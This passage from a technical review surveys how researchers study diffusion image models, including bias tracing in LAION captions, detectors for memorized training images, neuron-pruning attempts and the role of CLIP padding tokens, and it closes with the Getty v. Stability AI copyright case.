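So far, almost no studies of internal representations have used the model's training images. Even Chen and colleagues, who took their prompts from training captions, recorded activations from images that Stable Diffusion generated.

### What each method needs

| Method | Prompts | Labels | Weights | Recorded activations | Original training images |
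|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting attributes in sampled images | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Linear probes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Attention maps | yes | only to score the maps | yes | yes | no |
| Patching and prompt injection | yes, in pairs | a score for the picture | yes | for patching | no |
| Sparse autoencoders | up to 1.5 million | only to name features | yes | yes | no |
| Natural-language readers | 500,000 | question-answer pairs | yes | yes | no |
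| Conceptor | the concept's name | no | yes | no | no |
| Warning signs of memorization | the suspected prompt | known cases, to set a threshold | yes | for attention signals | no |
| Tracing a bias to the data | yes | yes | no | no | yes, with captions |
| Confirming a copy | yes | no | no | no | yes |

A few of the probing studies used real photographs, but these didn't have to come from the training set. Anyone with the weights can therefore study a model like FLUX, whose developer hasn't released the training data.

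Generated images can't show where an association came from. Suppose a model draws 95% of its lighthouses white. Perhaps 95% of the lighthouses in its training images were white, or perhaps only 70% were and the model exaggerates the majority. The text encoder may also link the word "lighthouse" to whiteness, or guidance may favour the most typical picture. In all of these cases, a probe could find "white" in the activations and steering could turn the tower red, so neither result would distinguish between them. Conceptor's word lists also can't show which captions, if any, an association came from.

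The choice of prompts limits what researchers can find, as it does in output-based studies. A sparse autoencoder trained on a million ordinary pictures is unlikely to find a feature for something the model draws in response to one unusual caption.

### Tracing a bias to the training captions

Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, could check whether Stable Diffusion exaggerates the gender bias in its training dataset, LAION, because they had access to the data. They compared the gender ratio for various occupations in the model's pictures with the ratio in LAION. At first, the model seemed to amplify the bias considerably.

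Most of this amplification came from a mismatch between the training captions and the test prompts. Captions often state a person's gender, while the prompts didn't. A made-up example shows why this matters. Suppose 1,000 training captions mention an engineer:

- 300 of them state the gender, often because the writer found it notable ("female engineer"), and 200 of these pictures show women.
- The other 700 just say "engineer", and 70 of these pictures show women.

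Women make up 27% of the whole set but only 10% of the pictures with a plain caption. Given the prompt "an engineer", a model that learned the data perfectly would produce women 10% of the time. This matches the pictures with similar captions, so the model would not be amplifying the bias, though comparing its output with the whole set would suggest strong amplification. When Seshadri and colleagues accounted for such differences, the measured amplification fell drastically.

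The pictures and activations would have been the same under either explanation, so only the captions could distinguish between the two explanations. This comparison still doesn't prove that the captions caused the bias. Proving that would require retraining the model on altered data, which Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues could do because they worked with small models and pictures of coloured shapes.

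LAION has become harder to access. The organization behind it has only ever published captions and web addresses, so researchers have to download the pictures from the original sites. It withdrew its largest dataset, LAION-5B, in December 2023, after Stanford researchers found links to suspected child sexual abuse material, and released a cleaned version in August 2024. Researchers still use LAION data, but the pictures disappear as websites change. This may be why *How Diffusion Models Memorize* (Kim, Kim and Lee, 2025) had training images for only 446 of the 500 prompts on a standard list of suspected copies.

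### The first extraction studies

Memorization is the hardest case to study without the training data because the question is about that data. Researchers usually distinguish two forms. In verbatim memorization, the model reproduces a training image almost pixel for pixel. In template memorization, it reproduces part of the image, such as the background or an object, or keeps the composition while colours and textures vary.

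The first large studies of copying in diffusion models looked for it in the generated pictures. *Detecting, Explaining, and Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes two approaches. Gowthami Somepalli and colleagues searched the training data for close matches to generated pictures, which requires having that data. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues generated many pictures from each prompt with different random seeds and looked for prompts that kept giving nearly the same one. This second approach can flag a prompt without the training data, but confirming the copy still requires finding the original.

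Ordinary sampling is unlikely to find such cases, since the copy may appear for only one caption among billions. The early studies and the lists that followed therefore started from training captions. Most work on the subject is still based on the list of 500 prompts that Ryan Webster published in 2023.

Researchers mostly compare pictures using SSCD, a neural network trained to recognize copies even after changes such as a colour shift. It turns each picture into a vector, and researchers usually count one picture as a copy of another if the cosine similarity between their vectors is above 0.7.

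### A warning sign in the noise prediction

An ordinary prompt produces different pictures from different starting noise, but a memorized prompt produces the same picture almost regardless of the noise. Wen and colleagues reasoned that the text of a memorized prompt must influence the image unusually strongly, and that this influence should be measurable.

Classifier-free guidance already computes the two noise predictions this requires, with the prompt $c$ and with an empty prompt $\varnothing$. The warning sign is the average size of the difference over $T$ steps:

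$$d = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \big\lVert \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \varnothing) \big\rVert_2.$$

A large $d$ suggests memorization. One sentence in the paper mistakenly states the opposite, but its figures make the direction clear. The measurement adds almost no computation and requires neither the finished picture nor any training image.

Wen and colleagues tested it on Stable Diffusion v1 with Webster's 500 prompts and 2,000 others that they assumed weren't memorized. The table compares it with Carlini and colleagues' method, which looks for near-identical pictures. The AUC is the chance that a memorized prompt scores higher than an ordinary one. The next column gives the share of memorized prompts caught when the threshold wrongly flags 1% of ordinary ones.

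| Signal | Pictures per prompt | Steps | AUC | Caught at 1% false alarms | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar pictures, compared by pixels | 16 | 50 | 0.676 | 27.1% | 40.7 |
| Similar pictures, compared by SSCD | 16 | 50 | 0.934 | 52.3% | 39.6 |
| Size of the difference | 1 | 1 | 0.960 | 76.0% | 0.2 |
| Size of the difference | 1 | 10 | 0.989 | 94.4% | 1.9 |
| Size of the difference | 4 | 10 | 0.998 | 98.2% | 7.5 |

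One denoising step of one picture was more informative than 16 finished pictures. A service could therefore stop a suspicious run almost immediately.

The same quantity can show which words are responsible for the copying. Wen and colleagues calculated how strongly a small change to each token's vector would affect $d$. In their examples, changing the two highest-scoring tokens usually ended the copying, while extensive changes to other words didn't. Some of these tokens were symbols or trivial words that people would be unlikely to suspect.

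### Why copying shows at the first step

A copy is detectable even when the latent is still pure noise. Kim and colleagues explain this using the clean-image estimate, which the network can compute with or without the prompt.

From pure noise and no prompt, the best estimate is close to the average of all training latents, $\mu$. With an ordinary prompt, it is an average over the many pictures that fit. But if the network has learned one caption and its picture very well, the estimate with that caption is already close to the training latent $z^*$. Guidance with scale $s$ then gives approximately

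$$\mu + s\,(z^* - \mu),$$

so whatever distinguishes the training image from the average is exaggerated $s$ times, or 7.5 times at the setting they used.

This guided estimate shapes the latent for the next step. The prediction without the prompt now receives a latent that contains traces of the training image, so it starts to move towards that image too. At the last step, the error in the finished latent is

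$$z_0 - z^* = (\hat{z}_c - z^*) + (s-1)(\hat{z}_c - \hat{z}_\varnothing),$$

where $\hat{z}_c$ and $\hat{z}_\varnothing$ are the estimates with and without the prompt. The result is a close copy if both estimates have reached the training image by then.

The gap between the two estimates is the warning sign in another form. With the noise weights $\alpha_t$ and $\sigma_t$ from the first section,

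$$\hat{z}_c - \hat{z}_\varnothing = -\frac{\sigma_t}{\alpha_t}\,\big(\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\varnothing)\big).$$

The gap is large for memorized prompts because one estimate is near a particular picture while the other is near the average of all pictures. It can be small either because both estimates have reached the training image or because neither is near it. Researchers therefore can't use a small gap to rule copying in or out unless they know at what point in the run they measured it and what the two estimates look like.

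The mathematics assumes that the network makes the best possible predictions, which real networks only approximate, but the experiments are consistent with the main steps. On Stable Diffusion v1.4, the first estimate was closer to the paired training image for memorized prompts than for others, and the gap stayed larger over most of the run.

The account also suggests how false alarms could arise. A prompt like "a plain black square" should give an estimate that is far from the average training picture and nearly the same for every seed, even though no particular training image is involved.

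### Warning signs in the attention

Cross-attention gives a second kind of signal. Jie Ren and colleagues found in 2024 that for memorized prompts, image positions concentrate their attention on a few tokens. One can measure this by the entropy of the attention weights $a_k$,

$$H = -\sum_k a_k \log a_k,$$

which is highest when all tokens get equal weight. In the earlier lighthouse example, the tower's weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 have an entropy of 0.83, compared with 1.10 for three equal weights.

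*Exploring Local Memorization in Diffusion Models via Bright Ending Attention* (2024) found that in the last denoising steps of a memorized picture, attention gathers on the end-of-text token, which marks where the prompt stops. This makes the token's attention map bright, which is why the pattern is called a "bright ending".

The pattern isn't universal. *You Don't Need All That Attention* (Zhao, Triantafillou and Triantafillou, 2026) confirmed the peak at the end-of-text token for verbatim copies in Stable Diffusion v1.4, but several other tokens had peaks as high or higher. For template copies in Stable Diffusion v2.0, the end-of-text token got less attention than in ordinary pictures during the early steps and about the same amount later. Zhao and colleagues attribute the difference to the type of memorization, but it may also be partly due to the models, which had different text encoders.

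### How reliable are the detectors?

*Detecting and Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models Through Anisotropy of the Log-Probability* (Asthana and Belagiannis, 2026) compared four internal signals that work before any denoising. Two were Ren and colleagues' attention signal and the size of the difference between predictions. A third, which Dongjae Jeon and colleagues introduced in 2025, measures how sharply the model's learned probability peaks around one picture.

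Their own signal combines the size of the difference with its direction. They argue that near the end of a run, a memorized prompt mostly reinforces the direction the model would take without it, while an ordinary prompt adds a new direction. To save time, they give the network pure noise and set its time input to almost zero, as if the image were nearly finished, rather than waiting for the end of the run. The theory describes latents close to a training image, so it doesn't fully explain why this shortcut works.

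| Signal, from one noise sample | SD 1.4, AUC | SD 1.4, caught at 1% false alarms | SD 2.0, AUC | SD 2.0, caught at 1% false alarms | Seconds for ten prompts, SD 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention (Ren and colleagues) | 0.846 | 11.6% | 0.848 | 0% | 0.05 |
| Size (Wen and colleagues) | 0.976 | 89.6% | 0.948 | 73.9% | 0.40 |
| Sharpness (Jeon and colleagues) | 0.987 | 90.8% | 0.959 | 74.0% | 5.40 |
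| Size and direction (Asthana and Belagiannis) | 0.994 | 93.5% | 0.953 | 79.1% | 1.10 |

The attention signal was much weaker than the others at this stage, which fits the finding that the bright ending appears late. With four noise samples per prompt, the sharpness signal and the combined signal were almost equal on both models, and the simple size measure was only slightly weaker.

The results depend heavily on the ordinary prompts used for comparison. At one step, the size measure detected 76% of the 500 memorized prompts in the original study and 90% of the same prompts in the newer comparison. The newer comparison used only 500 ordinary prompts, so five of them set the threshold for a 1% false-alarm rate.

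Even a 1% false positive rate is high for a behaviour this rare. If one in 10,000 prompts sent to a service is memorized, fewer than one in a hundred flagged prompts would be memorized ones.

The test set's labels are also uncertain. *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings* notes that Webster labelled only 345 of his 500 candidates as a known type of memorization, and only 86 as a verbatim copy of the image paired with the prompt. Some prompts give a copy only with particular seeds, and some pictures match a training image other than the paired one. When Kim and colleagues generated 20 pictures for each of their 446 prompts, only 135 prompts gave any picture with an SSCD similarity above 0.7 to the paired image. The rest may include template copies, which SSCD often misses, and copies of other images. But studies that treat all 500 candidates as memorized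 are partly measuring agreement with uncertain labels.

The detectors can run without training images, but researchers needed those images to test whether the detectors work. Only the developers of newer models can easily repeat that test. Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2026) say in *Finding Dori* that Stable Diffusion v1.4 is the only model with a comprehensive public list of memorized prompts. Developers now clean and deduplicate their data more carefully, which probably reduces copying. Without similar lists, a low score on a model such as FLUX is hard to interpret.

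### Finding the copied part of a picture

A score for a whole prompt can't show which part of the picture is copied. In template memorization, the rest of the picture may be new and change with every seed, so the picture looks original. Wen and colleagues also found that template copies tended to give a somewhat smaller $d$ than verbatim copies.

Gu, Wang and Wang (2026), in *TACO*, use the same two noise predictions to map the copied region. They estimate the curvature at each position of the latent, meaning how sharply the difference between the predictions responds to small changes at that position. For memorized pictures, curvature rises steeply at the end of the run and stays in the same places from step to step. TACO averages it over the last two of 50 steps and smooths it somewhat along the edges of objects.

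The table gives the IoU with reference masks of the copied regions. Each model has two columns, one for partial copies only and one that also includes pictures without copying, for which the correct mask is empty.

| Method | SD 1.4, partial copies | SD 1.4, all pictures | SD 2.1, partial copies | SD 2.1, all pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marking the whole picture | 0.563 | 0.386 | 0.648 | 0.493 |
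| Bright ending | 0.693 | 0.467 | 0.794 | 0.815 |
| Difference between predictions | 0.826 | 0.847 | 0.781 | 0.814 |
| Curvature, one step | 0.907 | 0.907 | 0.938 | 0.908 |
| TACO | 0.942 | 0.926 | 0.957 | 0.923 |

The first row shows that the copied region covers more than half of the average partial copy, so even the crudest answer scores fairly well. On Stable Diffusion v1.4, the bright ending does only modestly better. Curvature is much more accurate, and Gu and colleagues' refinements to it add a few points.

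Whole-image copying is therefore easiest to detect at the start of a run, while these methods locate partial copying at the end. A service that stops suspicious runs after one step would save the most computation, but it would not get a map of what the model was copying.

### Does a copied image sit in a few neurons?

If a model has stored a training image, it might be possible to find the weights that hold it and delete them. In 2024, Dominik Hintersdorf and colleagues introduced NeMo, a method that does this for individual neurons in the cross-attention layers of Stable Diffusion. It looks at the layers that compute the value vectors, and works in two stages:

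1. It compares each neuron's activation for a memorized prompt with its normal range and keeps the neurons with unusually strong activations.
2. It tests the influence of those neurons on the copying one by one, discards those that don't matter, and switches off the rest.

Often only a few neurons remained, and switching them off left the model's other pictures largely intact. Kowalczuk and colleagues, including Hintersdorf, measured the effect on verbatim copies. Without any intervention, the model reproduced 98% of the images in at least one of ten pictures generated from their original captions. NeMo reduced this to 20%, and a similar method, which applies a pruning technique called Wanda to about 1% of the weights in certain feed-forward layers, reduced it to zero.

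Kowalczuk and colleagues found that the altered models could still produce most of the images from inputs other than the original captions. The deletions had broken the link between each caption and its image without removing the image, so their effect is not strong evidence that the copies were stored in those few places.

They then tested whether a memorized image has a fixed place in the network. For one training image, they collected 100 different text inputs that all make the model generate it, and recorded the activations at the first denoising step, using the same starting noise each time. If the image had a fixed place, these activations should be more alike than those for 100 prompts that produce different memorized images. The two sets were about equally varied in the layers NeMo examines, and the activations for the single image were only slightly more alike in the layers Wanda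 examines.

Both methods also chose different weights for different inputs. For Wanda, the overlap between the sets chosen for two inputs, measured by intersection over union (IoU), was below 0.6 in most layers. For NeMo, it was about 0.6 in the first layer and above 0.8 in the others. NeMo's high values are misleading because it tended to choose no neurons in three of the seven layers, and the measure counts two empty sets as perfect agreement. Wanda found supposed memorization weights in every layer.

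The activation result is weaker for NeMo's layers than it appears, because a value vector in cross-attention depends only on the text. 100 very different text inputs would therefore give different value vectors even if the image were stored in one compact group of weights later in the network. The feed-forward layers are a better test because their activations also depend on the image. But at the first step the image is still noise, and the activations might become more alike as the same picture emerges.

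Attempts to remove the images provide some further evidence that the information is spread widely. Pruning 10% of the weights with Wanda, instead of 1%, removed the images but badly damaged the model's other pictures. Fine-tuning all the weights reduced the share of recoverable images to 2% without a loss of quality, while training only a small low-rank adapter failed. A different adapter or pruning rule might do better, however.

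Both sides can be partly right. NeMo's neurons seem to affect how a particular caption retrieves an image, but the image itself doesn't seem to depend on them. Lu and colleagues' distinction between avoiding a concept and destroying it applies here. Blocking the caption may be enough for a company that only offers its model as a service, but it isn't enough for one that releases the weights.

### The role of padding

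CLIP's text encoder always returns 77 vectors, so the software pads short prompts. In Stable Diffusion v1.4, it does this by repeating the end-of-text token. The known memorized prompts all have fewer than 40 tokens, so each produces more than 30 near-copies of the end-of-text vector, which summarizes the whole caption.

*Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings* tested which vectors matter for 458 prompts that reliably produce verbatim copies. The table shows the SSCD similarity between the normal picture and the picture generated after each change.

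| Change to the text vectors | Similarity to the normal picture |
|---|---|
| Replace the end-of-text vector with zeros | 0.95 |
| Replace the vectors for the prompt's words with zeros | 0.42 |
| Replace the padding vectors with zeros | 0.07 |
| Keep only the start token and the words | 0.04 |

Removing only the end-of-text vector has little effect because the padding repeats it. Removing the padding stops the copying, even with the words and the end-of-text vector still in place. The padding's effect also complicates the interpretation of the bright ending, because several padding tokens next to the end-of-text token received extra attention too.

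A simple repair follows from this. Padding with exclamation marks instead of end-of-text tokens reduced the similarity to 0.14, and zeroing the end-of-text vector as well reduced it to 0.08. On 1,500 ordinary prompts, measured image quality and match to the prompt barely changed.

The paper also attributes the rarity of verbatim copies in Stable Diffusion v2.1 to its different padding rather than to the removal of duplicate training images. This claim is harder to accept because v2.1 also has a different text encoder and different training data, so comparing the two models can't isolate the effect of padding. The repair shows that v1.4 retrieves its copies through the padding, but not that training it with different padding would have made it memorize fewer images, since it might have learned to retrieve them another way. Retraining v1.4 with only the padding changed would settle the question.

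### What would prove a copy?

A large difference between predictions, a peak in the attention and near-identical pictures from many seeds are good reasons to suspect a copy, but none of them can identify the original. A curvature map can outline a copied sofa, but it doesn't show whose photograph the sofa came from, or whether the model learned it from one picture or a hundred catalogue pictures with the same layout.

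Proof of copying usually requires a candidate image, but not always the whole dataset. A photographer who suspects copying can compare the model's pictures with their own. Someone with the model's weights can also run a membership test, described briefly by Wen and colleagues, which adds noise to the candidate image and measures how accurately the model predicts that noise. Models tend to do better on images they were trained on. But this score can also give false alarms, and a model may be unable to reproduce an image that was in its training set. A near-exact match between a distinctive photograph and a generated picture is much more convincing. But the model may have learned from another copy of the photograph elsewhere on the web, and only the training data could show which copy was used.

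Whether a model's weights legally contain copies is a separate question, and the leading British case is still unsettled. On 4 November 2025, the High Court ruled on Getty Images' case against Stability AI, the developer of Stable Diffusion. Wilkins (2025), in *High Court decision on the Getty Images (US) Inc. and Others*, reports that the court accepted that an "article" in copyright law can be intangible, which could include a model. But the judge found that the trained model was not an infringing copy because it did not store or reproduce Getty's works, according to the law firm Ward Hadaway. The court did find limited trade mark infringement, because a few pictures from early versions had features resembling Getty's watermark. It did not rule on the training itself, since Getty had withdrawn that claim for lack of evidence that the training took place in the UK. In December 2025, Getty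 got permission to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy". It argues that a model can be one without containing an actual copy. The judge said the point had "potentially far-reaching ramifications for AI models", as Tobitt (2025) reports. The case went to the Court of Appeal in 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*.
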